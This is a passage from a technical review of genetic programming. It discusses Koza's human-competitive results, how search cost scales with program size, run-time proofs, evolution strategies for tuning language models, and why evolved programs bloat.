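- (C) It is at least as good as a result in an archive kept by an internationally recognized panel of experts.
- (D) It deserves publication as a new scientific result, whatever produced it.
- (E) It is at least as good as the latest human solution to a long-standing problem on which people have made steady progress.
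- (F) It is at least as good as something that counted as an achievement when people first discovered it.
- (G) It solves a problem of indisputable difficulty in its field.
- (H) It wins or holds its own in a regulated competition against people or programs written by people.

The 76 results that Koza counted in 2010 come from fields that include antennas, quantum computing, game playing and software repair. The count shows how widely people have applied the method, but the standard for inclusion varies a lot. Criteria A, B and F allow comparison with old work, so a result can count even if it is a circuit that any electronics student could look up. The "holds its own" standard is also generous. One of the 76 is a soccer-playing program that finished in the middle of a field of 34 human-written programs at a 1998 robot soccer competition. Criteria D and E are harder to dismiss, because they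 require something new or at least as good as the best that people have done.

### What evolved and what the engineers supplied

The low-pass filter in the table, a circuit that lets low frequencies through and blocks high ones, is a good example of what the group's method could do. The engineers supplied a simple starting circuit, a set of construction steps, a circuit simulator and the performance requirements. The construction steps could insert a component, such as a capacitor or an inductor (a coil that resists changes in current), or connect parts in series or in parallel. Each evolved program was a set of instructions for building on the starting circuit. The computer scored each program by simulating the resulting circuit and checking how well it passed low frequencies and blocked high ones.

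The best of the random circuits had a single capacitor that diverted part of the signal to ground. This made it a poor filter, but one that selection could improve. The best circuit at the end of the run was a ladder with seven rungs, each consisting of a capacitor like the first one and an inductor in the path of the signal. It met the requirements and infringed the patent that George Campbell received in 1917. Evolution had determined how many components to use, how to connect them and what values to give them, without any instruction to build a ladder.

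The group's work on lenses followed the same pattern. The goal of one run was to match a lens system that Albert König patented in 1940. The run's main primitive added a layer of material, such as a type of glass or air, and a surface with a chosen curvature and distance from the previous surface. These are the details in one row of lens designers' standard table. The best random design was a single lens that focused light very roughly where it should. The best evolved design had four lenses, met the requirements and infringed König's patent.

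Koza emphasizes how little the engineers had to know to choose these primitives. The lens primitives contained no laws of optics or rules of thumb about good design. But the simulator used to score every program did contain the laws of optics. People also supplied the requirements. The engineers learned from König's patent what a good lens should do and that such a lens was possible. Still, this help was general. A circuit simulator works for amplifiers and thermometers as well as filters, and it doesn't contain a design for any of them.

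Koza discusses twelve runs that aimed to match patented inventions, six for circuits patented in 2000 or 2001 and six for lens systems. Only one result in each group infringed the patent. The other ten met the requirements in a different way, though some used the same basic idea as the original inventor.

Other successful groups built in more knowledge. *Analyzing a Decade of Human-Competitive (“HUMIE”) Winners* (Kannappan, Spector and colleagues, 2014) reviewed the 42 winners from 2004 to 2013 of the Humies, an annual prize for human-competitive results from any kind of evolutionary search. Genetic programming produced 22 of them and genetic algorithms 15. Twenty winners solved design problems and only four solved programming problems. Twenty-nine met criterion D, which requires a result to be publishable as new science regardless of how it was produced, so most winners had done more than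 reinvent something old.

Koza had argued that genetic programming delivers a lot of artificial intelligence for a small amount of human intelligence. Kannappan and colleagues saw that many Humies winners combined evolution with specialist knowledge, and concluded that a high ratio of artificial to human intelligence is the wrong goal. They recommend giving the system as much human knowledge as possible and asking whether it adds something useful. Two of them had won eight Humies between them, so they were not neutral about the prize, but their conclusion makes the method look less self-sufficient. Their advice is sensible for an engineer, and it also means that a prize-winning result may owe much of its quality to what people already knew.

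### Did results grow with computing power?

Koza claims that genetic programming produced more results, and more impressive ones, as computers got faster. His evidence comes from the five systems his group used between 1987 and 2002.

| System | Period | Petacycles per day | Speed relative to the first | Human-competitive results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One Texas Instruments Lisp machine | 1987–1994 | 0.00216 | 1 | 0 |
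| 64 transputers | 1994–1997 | 0.02 | 9 | 2 |
| 64-processor Parsytec | 1995–2000 | 0.44 | 204 | 12 |
| 70 Alpha processors | 1999–2001 | 3.2 | 1,481 | 2 |
| 1,000 Pentium II processors | 2000–2002 | 30 | 13,900 | 12 |

The last system was the cluster at Genetic Programming Inc. It had 500 ordinary computer cases, each with two processors and no hard disk, and needed two 25-ton air conditioners. It could hold a population of ten million large programs.

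In 2002 the group ran the cluster on a single problem for 28.8 days, compared with 3.4 days for its typical run. At 30 petacycles a day, the run used about 860 petacycles, or 75 times as many as the voltage reference circuit required. The problem was to design a general-purpose controller, a device that keeps something such as a motor at a chosen setting. The run produced two inventions for which Koza and two colleagues received a patent in 2005.

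The counts in the last column (0, 2, 12, 2, 12) are weak support for Koza's claim. The Pentium cluster was about 68 times as fast as the Parsytec but produced the same number of results. It took roughly two years instead of five, so its yearly rate was only about 2.5 times as high. The 70 Alphas were seven times as fast as the Parsytec but produced a sixth as many results. The counts also depend on how many problems the group chose to attempt and how long it used each machine.

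Koza's stronger evidence is the kind of result each system produced. The Lisp machine solved toy problems, the transputers produced results unrelated to patents, and the Parsytec matched twentieth-century patents. The Pentium cluster matched patents from 2000 and 2001, and its longest run produced patentable inventions. The group would have struggled to do the later work on the earlier machines. Each of the six recent circuits took about 100 petacycles, which would have taken the Lisp machine more than 120 years.

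As its computers got faster, Koza's group also gained experience, improved its software and moved on to harder targets because it had already hit the easier ones. A patent's date is not a good measure of difficulty either. Koza lists several reasons for caution, including that a cycle does different amounts of work on different machines and that simulators took most of the time. He claims only a broad correlation, which the evidence supports.

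Finding more with more computing doesn't show that a search is efficient, because even the worst search does that. Koza puts his group's total gain in computing at 130,660 times, counting the long run on the last cluster. The same gain would cut the blind search for the twenty-digit password from about three million years to about 24, even though blind search doesn't use its failed guesses to choose later ones.

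To show that genetic programming was efficient, the group would have needed to run another method, such as random search or a hill climber, on the same problems with the same amount of computing and compare the success rates. It would also help to know how quickly the computing required rises as the target gets larger, because a steep enough rise would cancel any gain in speed. The filter run does suggest that selection helped, because a random program is very unlikely to contain seven properly connected rungs with suitable values, and the best random circuit had only one working part. Genetic programming probably beat blind guessing there by a wide margin, but the patent results can't show whether it beat other guided searches.

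Genetic programming also takes expert time, as Koza pointed out in a 2001 interview for MIT Technology Review's *Origin of the Patents*. Asked when his programs would invent something new, he said that they probably already had without anyone knowing, and that an expert would have to examine tens of thousands of surviving designs to find out. Faster processors increase the number of designs to examine. Checking a design against an existing patent is much easier, which may be one reason Koza's group did so much of it.

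### Faster hardware and newer winners

In 2010 Koza predicted that computing speed would keep doubling about every 18 months, so that an 80-hour run would take about 48 minutes a decade later. The hardware available for genetic programming has sped up at least that much. Nvidia rates its H100, a graphics processor introduced in 2022 and no longer its fastest, at about 67 trillion ordinary-precision calculations per second. Koza's cluster could do 0.35 trillion, assuming one calculation per cycle. On paper, a single H100 could do the arithmetic of the 28.8-day run in under four hours.

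In practice, the speedup from a graphics processor varies a great deal. The processor is fast when it can do the same operation on thousands of numbers at once, as when it tests one formula on a million data points. It is less suited to circuit simulators and programs full of branches and loops, because different cases need different operations at the same moment.

Cheaper computing has not made traditional genetic programming dominant even at its own prize. The Humies drew 11 entries in 2004 and 15 in 2025. Koza still sponsors them, and SIGEvolution's *Volume 18, Issue 3* (2025) describes the 2025 winners:

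- The gold award went to a system that started from 169 policy models for the COVID-19 pandemic, which human experts had submitted to a competition. It converted them into neural networks, then recombined and refined them. The resulting policies did better than those of either the experts or AI alone, as judged on real-world data.
- The silver award went to LLaMEA, in which a language model writes and revises optimization algorithms. Some of these beat leading human-designed algorithms on a standard set of five-variable problems.
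- One bronze award went to a method for focusing the electrical stimulation from cochlear implants, and the other to a system that designs crystals for drug tablets by combining evolution with generative neural networks.

Of these four winners, only the crystal system is listed as genetic programming among the 2025 Humies entries. Three other finalists used genetic programming but did not win. The gold winner fits the advice of Kannappan and colleagues almost exactly, because it began with the work of more than 100 expert teams.

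Four of the six finalists on the Humies page for 2026 used some form of genetic programming, alone or with other methods. One, AutoNumerics-Zero, combines it with evolution strategies to search for better ways to compute mathematical functions. This problem suits evolution because a computer can measure each candidate's error quickly and exactly.

Another 2026 finalist, ShinkaEvolve, uses a language model to write new programs. On the entry form that Humies (2026) posted, its makers claim criteria C and D, partly for a slightly better way to pack 26 circles. They report that the search needed only about 150 candidate programs. Koza's runs in the 1990s averaged 32.8 million, though on different problems. Evaluating programs took nearly all the computing in Koza's runs, whereas ShinkaEvolve's count leaves out the computing needed to run its language model.

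## Why the search slows as programs get larger

Between 1987 and 2002, Koza's group increased its computing power about 130,000-fold. Such a gain lets the search find larger programs, but how much larger depends on how fast the computation needed grows with program size.

The number of possible programs rises extremely fast. A tree with n two-argument functions has n + 1 leaves. If the primitive set has F functions and T variables and constants, the number of different trees is

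Catalan(n) × F^n × T^(n+1).

Catalan(n) is the number of shapes the tree can have, which is 1, 2, 5 and 14 for n from 1 to 4. F^n is the number of ways to fill in the functions, and T^(n+1) is the number of ways to fill in the leaves.

With F = 4 and T = 3, there are about 3 × 10^15 trees with 10 functions and 7.5 × 10^31 with 20, although a formula with 20 functions still fits on one line. A computer that tested a million trees a second would take about a century to test all the trees with 10 functions and about 2 × 10^18 years to test all those with 20.

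### Why the count does not settle the difficulty

Many trees compute the same thing, so a problem usually has more than one solution. The four functions and two leaves (x and 1) in the earlier crossover example give 5,120 trees with three function nodes. Of these, 20 equal x² + x + 1, including x + (x × x + 1) and 1 + x × (x + 1), so the solution density is 1 in 256. The formula x⁴ also needs three function nodes, but only five of the 5,120 trees compute it, one for each tree shape.

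There are also more solutions among larger trees, since adding zero to a correct program's result makes a longer program that is still correct. In their 2002 book *Foundations of Genetic Programming*, William Langdon and Riccardo Poli argued that as random programs get longer, the share with any given behaviour tends to settle at a fixed value. Past some length, then, solutions are no rarer among long programs than among somewhat shorter ones.

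That fixed value can still be too small for a search to have any real chance of success. There are 65,536 different true-or-false functions of four inputs and about 1.8 × 10^19 of six inputs, so most of them must be very rare among random programs. Langdon also found that most long random programs give the same output whatever the input, in simple models of a computer whose instructions overwrite memory. Each overwrite can destroy information about the input, and later instructions can't restore it.

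So large programs are hard to find mainly because the problems that need them are demanding, and few programs of any length solve a demanding problem. The fitness landscape also matters, as the two tests for the twenty-digit password showed.

### Evolving a sorting program

*Toward Measuring the Scaling of Genetic Programming* (Stimpson, 2018, unreviewed) measured how solution density affects the length of a run. The task was to evolve a program that sorts a list of numbers. Each run began with 20 random programs of equal length, and in each generation the four fittest became parents. Crossover cut two parents at the same point and swapped the ends, and some statements then mutated.

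Stimpson tested each program on shuffled lists of 10, 30 and 50 numbers, which it had to sort. It scored 1 for perfect order, −1 for reverse order and something in between for a partly sorted list. He repeated the evolution 1,000 times for the simplest language and 100 times for the others, and recorded the median number of generations. To measure density, he generated random programs and counted how many worked.

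He made the task harder by giving programs more variables. Two are enough for sorting, so the extra ones mostly add ways to write a wrong statement. As the number of variables went from 2 to 20, the density of working programs fell from 1 in 760 to 1 in 474,000, and the median run grew from 242 generations to 10,580. If G is the median number of generations and D is the density, the results roughly fit

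G ≈ K / √D,

where K is nearly constant. Under this relation, making solutions 100 times rarer makes a run ten times longer. In fact K crept up from 8.8 to 15.4, so the runs grew somewhat faster than the relation predicts.

The relation did not hold when Stimpson varied program length instead. With two variables, working programs were 6.6 times as common among programs of 20 statements as among programs of three. Evolution took 332 generations with the three-statement programs, so it should have taken about 130 with the longer ones, but it took 368. One likely reason is that a longer program has more places where a mutation can do damage.

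### Is evolution better than guessing?

Stimpson's figures let us compare evolution with random sampling. Random sampling has an even chance of finding a solution after about 0.69/D programs, where 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2. Evolution scores 20 programs per generation, so the median number it scores to find a solution is about 20 × G. The last two columns of the table are calculated from these formulas and were not reported by Stimpson.

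He used three programming languages. The first had ready-made loops and a statement that compares two numbers in the list and swaps them if they are out of order. With these, he could write a bubble sort, a simple standard sorting method, in three statements. The second language replaced the loops with jumps, tests and counters, which raised the length to 11 statements. The third also separated comparing from swapping, which raised it to 12.

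| Language | Variables | Solution density | Programs scored by evolution | Programs scored by guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ready-made loops | 2 | 1 in 760 | 4,800 | 530 |
| Ready-made loops | 10 | 1 in 43,000 | 53,000 | 30,000 |
| Ready-made loops | 20 | 1 in 474,000 | 212,000 | 329,000 |
| Jumps, with compare-and-swap | 2 | 1 in 386,000 | 602,000 | 268,000 |
| Jumps, with compare-and-swap | 10 | 1 in 5.1 million | 3.0 million | 3.5 million |
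| Jumps, with separate compare and swap | 2 | 1 in 31 million | 699,000 | 21.5 million |

Evolution takes about nine times as much work as guessing on the easiest problem, but only about a thirtieth as much on the problem with the rarest solutions. This is expected from the square-root relation, because when solutions become 100 times rarer, guessing takes 100 times as much work and evolution takes only ten times as much. Other factors matter besides the density of solutions, since in the language with jumps and compare-and-swap, evolution did about as well as guessing, or worse, even where solutions were very rare.

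A population of 20 may also have been a poor choice. With 80 programs, the easiest problem took a median of 18 generations, or 1,440 evaluations. That is far fewer than the 4,800 needed with 20 programs, but still more than guessing needs. On the two-variable problem with jumps and compare-and-swap, increasing the population from 20 to 1,280 cut the generations from about 33,000 to 5,500, but total evaluations rose more than tenfold.

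### A program of 160 statements

Stimpson also considered a hypothetical language with only ten possible statements, in which the number of working programs is the square root of the number of possible ones. There are 10^L programs with L statements, so the density of working programs is 10^(−L/2) and evolution takes on the order of 10^(L/4) generations.

A 20-statement program would then take about 10^5 generations, which is easy. Forty statements would take 10^10, 80 would take 10^20 and 160 would take 10^40, which no computer could ever finish. Stimpson points out that a competent programmer could write a 160-statement program in a day or two.

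In this example, ten times as much computing lets evolution find programs four statements longer, so a 130,000-fold increase adds about 20 statements. Guessing a 160-statement program would take around 10^80 attempts, and evolution needs about the square root of that number. That is an enormous improvement, but taking the square root only halves the exponent. With the same effort, evolution can find programs about twice as long as guessing can, but the effort it needs still grows exponentially with program length.

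The figure of 10^40 should not be read as a forecast, because Stimpson based his assumption about working programs on how their density changed as he added variables to programs of fixed length, and the relation he used had failed when he changed the length. A long program might be much easier to evolve if the search can build it in stages, or harder if partly finished versions get no credit.

### Parts that are useless alone

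Partial credit can work against the search, for example when evolving a sorting program in a language with jumps and compare-and-swap. A loop took five statements to build in that language, and an incomplete loop does little good, but a single compare-and-swap leaves the average list slightly better sorted. So a mutation that replaces part of a nearly finished loop with a compare-and-swap may raise the score, and selection will then favour the program with the broken loop.

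An unconditional swap has no such benefit on average. This may be why evolution did much better when comparing and swapping were separate statements, with a K of about 6 or 7, compared with 48 to 118 for compare-and-swap. Stimpson suggested this explanation but did not test it.

Stimpson also built a tiny problem in which evolution could get almost completely stuck. Each "program" was one of the 49 possible pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 6. The pairs (2, 5) and (5, 2) scored 8, six other pairs scored 6, and no pair scored 7. Getting from a pair that scored 6 to one that scored 8 required changing both numbers, but mutation could change only one at a time, and no single change raised the score. About a third of runs got stuck, and Stimpson watched one make no progress for 100 million generations. Random guessing would have an even chance of solving the problem within 17 tries.

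By contrast, evolution did well when it could improve each part separately. In another of his tests, a program was a list of numbers, each from 1 to 2,000, and its score was how many of them were 2,000. Lengthening the list from two numbers to ten made solutions about 10^26 times rarer but the median run only 12 times longer.

*Scalability of Genetic Programming and Probabilistic Incremental Program Evolution* (Ondas, Pelikan and Sastry, 2005) compares two problems that isolate this difference. The programs are trees whose leaves turn numbered switches on or off. The computer reads the leaves from left to right, and only the first instruction for each switch counts. If the leaves are "3 off, 1 on, 1 off, 2 off, 4 on, 3 off", switches 1 and 4 end up on. Both problems have the same goal, to turn every switch on, so they have the same solutions and the same solution density.

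In the ORDER problem, each switch that is on earns one point. In TRAP, the switches come in groups, and a group earns full marks only when all its switches are on. Otherwise, its score usually falls as more switches are turned on. A group of three might earn 0.75 with none on, 0.375 with one, 0 with two and 1 with all three. Turning on a second switch brings the program closer to the solution but lowers its score.

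Ondas and colleagues used crossover without mutation and increased the population until all 30 of their test runs succeeded. On ORDER, with 5 to 100 switches, the number of fitness evaluations grew like a low power of the number of switches. On TRAP, with 6 to 33 switches, it appeared to grow exponentially. ORDER was easy even though a random program has at most a 2^−100 (about 10^−30) chance of turning on all 100 switches.

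The published settings for TRAP are slightly odd because, in the formula that Ondas and colleagues give, they make every incomplete group score zero. That would leave the landscape flat within a group instead of misleading. Either way, partial progress on a group earns no reward. A second search method, which replaced crossover with a statistical model of the best programs, also did badly on TRAP, because the model treated each position in the tree as independent of the others. Ondas and colleagues concluded that some problems require a search that learns which parts belong together.

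Making smaller changes can also help. Yuan and Banzhaf (2022), in *Iterative Genetic Improvement*, note that replacing a random branch usually lowers a program's fitness. Their method keeps one current program and looks for a short list of edits that improves it. Each edit inserts, deletes or replaces a small piece. When the method can't find such a list, it replaces a whole branch with the best of many random ones and continues from there.

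One study generated 200 list-processing tasks from random programs with 10 to 15 nodes and allowed an hour for each. Standard genetic programming solved 65 tasks, and the study's own method solved 141. The gap was much smaller on 185 text-processing tasks, where standard genetic programming solved 159 and the study's method solved 172. The list tasks gave credit only for exactly correct outputs, while the text tasks also gave credit for nearly correct ones. That may explain part of the difference, although the tasks differed in other ways.

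### What researchers have proved

Researchers in run-time theory try to prove how the expected number of fitness evaluations grows with the size n of a problem, because experiments can't establish what happens at sizes nobody has tried. The main distinction is between polynomial growth, such as n³, and exponential growth, such as 2^n. Doubling n from 20 to 40 multiplies n³ by eight and 2^n by about a million.

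Most of the proofs concern a very simple version of genetic programming that has no crossover and keeps only one program instead of a population. It makes a random change to a copy of the program, then replaces the program with the copy if the copy is no worse. Each change inserts, deletes or substitutes a small piece of the program's tree. *Computational Complexity Analysis of Genetic Programming* (Lissovoi and Oliveto, 2018) surveys the results.

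Durrett, Neumann and O'Reilly proved that this search can solve ORDER in an expected time at most proportional to n times the largest size the tree reaches. If the tree stays reasonably small, the expected time grows polynomially with n, as in the experiments with crossover.

Mambrini and Oliveto studied programs that must return "true" only when all n inputs are true, with AND as the only function. A program that uses a of the inputs gives the wrong answer in 2^(n−a) − 1 of the 2^n possible cases, so each new input roughly halves the errors. If the program already uses i inputs, a change adds a missing one with probability (n − i)/3n. The expected total is therefore about

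3n × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n).

For 20 inputs, the search takes about 216 fitness evaluations. But each evaluation tests a program on all 1,048,576 possible cases, so it needs a lot of computation even though it tries few programs.

The result is very different if the program must return "true" when an odd number of inputs are true, with exclusive-or (XOR) as the only function. Every wrong program is then right in exactly half the cases. For instance, a program that leaves out one input is right when that input is false and wrong when it is true. It scores no better than a program that leaves out ten. Langdon and Poli compared this kind of landscape to a needle in a haystack.

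The search has to move at random, and random changes tend to take it further from the solution. Using an input twice cancels it out, so every input must appear an odd number of times. If 18 of 20 inputs already do, a randomly inserted input has a 90% chance of being one of those 18 and undoing some of the progress. Mambrini and Oliveto proved that the time needed grows nearly exponentially with the number of inputs, n, at least as fast as 2^(cn/log n) for some constant c.

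Stimpson also ran experiments on problems of this kind, using standard trees, populations of 1,000 and a function set that included XOR. With five inputs, the median run took 36 generations, or about 36,000 evaluations. Guessing would take about 35,000 by the same arithmetic as before, so crossover and a population gave no visible advantage there. This fits the theory, although the proofs don't cover crossover or populations.

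Adding functions can turn an easy problem into a hard one. Suppose programs for the AND problem may also use the opposite of each input. A program that requires some input to be both true and false will always return "false". With 20 inputs, that is correct in all but one of the 1,048,576 cases, so the program gets an almost perfect score, but the search gets stuck on it. Lissovoi and Oliveto report a proof that the simple search almost never finds the exact answer in polynomial time under these conditions.

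Other additions are less harmful. *Evolving Boolean Functions with Conjunctions and Disjunctions via Genetic Programming* (Doerr, Lissovoi and Oliveto, 2019) proves that a version of the search still solves the AND problem in polynomial time when OR is also available and the tree has a size limit. *(1+1) Genetic Programming With Functionally Complete Instruction Sets Can Evolve Boolean Conjunctions* (2023) extends the positive results to sets of functions that can express any true-or-false function, if a small error is acceptable. This is a weak guarantee for AND, because a program that always answers "false" already has a tiny error.

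How a test awards credit can matter just as much. Wagner, Neumann and colleagues studied the problem of evolving a tree whose leaves are in sorted order, which is much simpler than evolving a sorting program. When fitness was the number of pairs in the right order, a search that accepted only improvements took polynomial time if the tree stayed small. With four other reasonable measures, including the number of items in the right place, a search that made one small change at a time would never finish from some starting trees.

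The most recent result covers Cartesian genetic programming, which evolves a graph instead of a tree. *Runtime Analysis of Cartesian Genetic Programming in Evolving Boolean Functions* (Dang, Kalkreuth and Opris, 2026) proves that, for circuits with n inputs and D gates, the expected time for the AND problem grows no faster than nD⁵ if the search accepts only improvements, and no faster than nD⁴ if it also accepts equally good circuits. Accepting equally good circuits can help because a change with no immediate effect can make a later improvement possible. For the XOR problem, the paper proves that the time is exponential when the circuit has few spare gates.

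None of these programs has loops or memory, so the proofs don't show how long it takes to evolve ordinary software. But they do show that a small target program doesn't guarantee a quick search. The smallest solutions to the AND and XOR problems have the same number of functions, even though their search times differ.

### What "no free lunch" means here

David Wolpert and William Macready published the best-known versions of the no-free-lunch theorems in 1997. They considered every possible way to assign scores to a finite set of candidates. Averaged over all of these assignments with equal weight, any two search methods that never test the same candidate twice perform equally well, even if one of them chooses at random. The theorems can therefore seem to show that evolution has no advantage over guessing.

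For example, suppose three programs can each score 0 or 1, which gives eight possible sets of scores. If the first program scores 1, four sets remain possible. The second program scores 1 in two of them and 0 in the other two, so the first score doesn't help in choosing what to test next.

On real problems, the programs x + 1 and 1 + x always get the same score because they compute the same thing, but this average includes assignments in which one scores very well and the other very badly. The theorems therefore don't rule out genetic programming doing better than guessing at sorting numbers or designing circuits. They do imply that no method is better on every conceivable problem, so any advantage has to come from how well the method suits the problem. They don't establish how fast the required computation grows with program size on the problems people care about.

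### Why tuning a language model is easier

Evolution works much better when each candidate is a list of numbers and small changes have small effects. In one of Stimpson's tests, fitness rose smoothly toward a single peak as ten numbers approached their targets. At the strictest setting, only about 1 in 4 × 10^37 candidates was close enough to count as a solution. The median run took about 632,000 generations, far fewer than the roughly 10^20 that the relation from the sorting experiments would have predicted.

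Evolution strategies, which evolve lists of numbers, have recently worked on far larger problems. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, used them to tune every weight in language models with up to 8 billion weights. Earlier work had typically used populations of 10,000 or more on models with at most a few million weights. Qiu and colleagues used a population of 30. Each generation had four steps:

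1. Make 30 copies of the model and add a little random noise to every weight.
2. Score each copy on the task.
3. Subtract the average score from each score and divide by the standard deviation.
4. Multiply each copy's noise by its adjusted score, average the results over all the copies, and add a small multiple of that average to the original weights.

In symbols, if θ is the list of weights, εₙ the noise in copy n, Zₙ its adjusted score, N the number of copies and α the step size, then

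θ(new) = θ + α × (1/N) × Σ Zₙεₙ.

The weights move toward noise that helped and away from noise that hurt. The method only runs and scores the models, so it doesn't need the gradient calculations usually used to train neural networks.

The main test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, it can make 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. The comparison was with two forms of reinforcement learning, the standard way to tune a model using scores. These are some of the accuracies for Alibaba's Qwen models and Meta's Llama models:

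| Model | Before tuning | Best reinforcement learning result | Evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion weights | 0.1% | 0.5% | 14.4% |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion | 10.0% | 32.5% | 60.5% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 31.2% | 55.1% | 66.8% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 8.1% | 51.3% | 61.2% |

Qiu and colleagues used the same settings for every evolution run but searched for good settings separately for each reinforcement learning run, so the comparison doesn't obviously favour evolution. However, these accuracies come from one kind of puzzle and from models that are small by 2026 standards. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* is no longer the only example. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) uses evolution strategies to train the relationship between a model's answer and its separate statement about whether it knows the answer. That relationship is awkward to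 train with gradients but easy to score.

*Neural Thickets* (Gan and Isola, 2026) offers a partial explanation for why 30 random directions are enough when there are billions to choose from. It defines solution density around a trained model as the probability that a random change to the model's weights raises its score by at least some margin, such as five percentage points. This density increased with model size, so adding weights seems to make improvements more common near a trained model's weights. In Stimpson's sorting experiments, by contrast, adding variables made solutions rarer.

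The two kinds of density are not directly comparable. Stimpson counted programs that solved the whole problem, out of all the programs the language allowed, while Gan and Isola counted improvements close to a model that was already good. That model came from training on huge amounts of text, and the random changes only had to refine it. None of this work shows that evolution could have found such a model from random weights.

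Programs also lack the smoothness that the method depends on. If two noisy copies of a model each do better than the original, moving the original partway toward both will often improve it too. But a program can't move halfway from a plus sign to a times sign, and combining half of one working sorting program with half of another usually produces a program that doesn't sort.

Even for language models, random changes produce improvements only when the useful region is wide enough. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) describes tests of 300 random changes at several noise levels on each of 18 models. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the search found improved versions of 12 models. For the three behaviours with the narrowest useful regions, it found no improved version of any model.

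## Why programs grow and improvement stalls

Search time depends partly on how large a program the problem needs. Evolved programs usually grow far beyond that size. This growth is called bloat. Many runs also stop improving before they find a solution.

### Growth after the problem is solved

*Long-Term Evolution of Genetic Programming Populations* (Langdon, 2017) measured bloat on the 6-multiplexer, a smaller version of the 11-multiplexer. Two of the six inputs select one of the other four, and a perfect score is 64, one point for each possible combination of inputs. Each generation had 500 programs, all made by crossover, and a program could grow to a million nodes.

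By generation 312 of the first run, every program had a perfect score. Nothing after that could raise fitness, but the programs kept growing. These sizes come from runs that Langdon describes as typical:

| Generation | Best score | Program size in nodes |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 64 | 15,495 (one program) |
| 500 | 64 | 16,831 (one program) |
| 2,500 | 64 | 82,482 (average) |
| 4,000 | 64 | 843 to 328,723 (smallest and largest) |

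Only 111 of the 15,495 nodes in the first program affected its output, and only 141 of the 16,831 in the second did. By generation 4,000, all the code that mattered in any of the 500 programs fitted into 721 positions around the root. The first run ended at generation 5,355, when crossover produced a program that hit the million-node limit.

Some of the growth is in code that affects what the program does. *On The Nature Of The Phenotype In Tree Genetic Programming* (2024) tracked average program size over 100 generations on several problems, with and without the code that had little or no effect. The full programs shrank at first and then grew quickly. The stripped versions also grew after some generations, but much more slowly.

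The time to run a tree is roughly proportional to its number of nodes. In Langdon's first run, an average of 497 nodes per program affected the output, so a population averaging 82,482 nodes per program takes about 166 times as long to score as one containing only the nodes that matter. A system can save much of this time by reusing results for branches that crossover did not change. In a later experiment, this and a related shortcut cut the number of operations by a factor of 27 to 41.

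Memory is harder to save. At one byte per node, 48 programs of 400 million nodes each take up 19 gigabytes, and twice that if the computer keeps the parents while it builds their children.

### Why selection favors longer programs

Inactive code can make crossover less likely to damage a program's children. Suppose 100 of a program's nodes affect its output. If the program has 200 nodes, a randomly placed crossover hits one of those 100 half the time. If it has 10,000, the chance is 1%. The longer program scores no better than the shorter one, but more of its children keep its score, so its descendants spread.

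Langdon's runs support this explanation. After generation 312, only about three children in 500, on average, had less than a perfect score. In a typical run, 90% of these damaged children had inherited their root from a smaller-than-average parent. Selection discarded the damaged children, which was enough to keep the average size rising over thousands of generations.

Most of the protection came from branches that returned the same value in every test case. For instance, an OR with an always-true input always returns true, which creates a fixed context like those McPhee and colleagues found. Over 500 generations, 99.6% of crossovers changed only code below a branch with a constant output.

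A related explanation is *removal bias*. According to *A Survey on Techniques of Improving Generalization Ability of Genetic Programming Solutions* (2012), inactive code tends to be low in the tree, in branches that are smaller than average. A crossover that leaves the score intact will therefore often remove a small branch, but the branch it inserts can be any size. As a result, the children that survive selection tend to gain more code than they lose.

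Langdon found some removal bias. Of 6,695 damaged children, 51% were smaller than the parent that supplied their root and 30% were larger. But this bias had a much weaker effect than the parent's own size.

Long programs also outnumber short ones at any given level of fitness, because there are many more long ways than short ways to write the same calculation. A random change that preserves the score is thus more likely to lead to a longer program. Evolved trees do resemble random samples of the possible programs. A random tree of two-argument functions with n nodes has a depth of about √(2πn), or 2,500 levels for a million nodes, and Langdon's evolved trees were close to that depth. However, when every program in his population had the same score, average size fell as well as rose. The greater number of long programs was evidently not enough to cause steady growth without differences in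 fitness for selection to act on.

The *crossover bias* explanation doesn't need inactive code. On average, crossover inserts as much code as it removes, so the mean size stays the same, but it produces many small programs and a few very large ones. Small programs tend to score badly, and when selection removes them, the average size goes up. *How Santa Fe Ants Evolve* (2013) cites a finding by Langdon and Poli that the average fitness of random programs rises with their size.

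Langdon compared the sizes in his runs with the spread that this theory predicts for crossover without selection. They matched well at the peak and at both extremes, but after generation 35 there was always at least one group of sizes more common than predicted. This is good evidence that crossover spreads sizes in roughly the predicted way, but it doesn't establish how much of the growth comes from removing small programs.

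All four processes could operate in the same run. The evidence for protection is the most direct, but it comes from populations that had already solved the problem. Crossover bias may matter more in early generations, when few programs contain much inactive code and small programs are much less fit than larger ones.

### Predicting size and controlling it

Because crossover leaves the mean size unchanged on average, selection alone determines the expected mean in the next generation. Poli and McPhee used this to predict it:

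expected mean size = Σ s × p(s),

where s is a size and p(s) is the probability that selection picks a program of that size.

Suppose half the programs in a population have 80 nodes each and a fitness of 9, and the other half have 120 nodes each and a fitness of 11. If selection is proportional to fitness, it picks an 80-node program with probability 0.45 and a 120-node program with probability 0.55. The mean size is now 100 nodes, and the expected mean in the next generation is 80 × 0.45 + 120 × 0.55 = 102 nodes.

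More generally, if F is the average fitness, the expected change in mean size is

Cov(size, fitness) / F.

The covariance measures how strongly size and fitness rise together. Here it is 20, and 20/10 gives the same growth of two nodes.

A *parsimony penalty* subtracts c points from a program's fitness for every node. This changes the covariance to

Cov(size, fitness) − c × Var(size),

where Var(size) is the variance of the sizes. The expected change is zero when

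c = Cov(size, fitness) / Var(size).

In the example, the variance is 400, so c is 20/400 = 0.05. The smaller programs then score 9 − 4 = 5 and the larger ones 11 − 6 = 5. Selection no longer favors either size, so the expected mean size stays at 100.

The system can recalculate c every generation, so the user doesn't have to guess a fixed penalty, which may be too small to stop growth or so large that tiny, useless programs fill the population. But the formula holds average size steady even if the problem needs larger programs, because it removes the advantage of both useful and useless code. It is also only approximate under tournament selection, where a program's chance of being selected depends on its rank.

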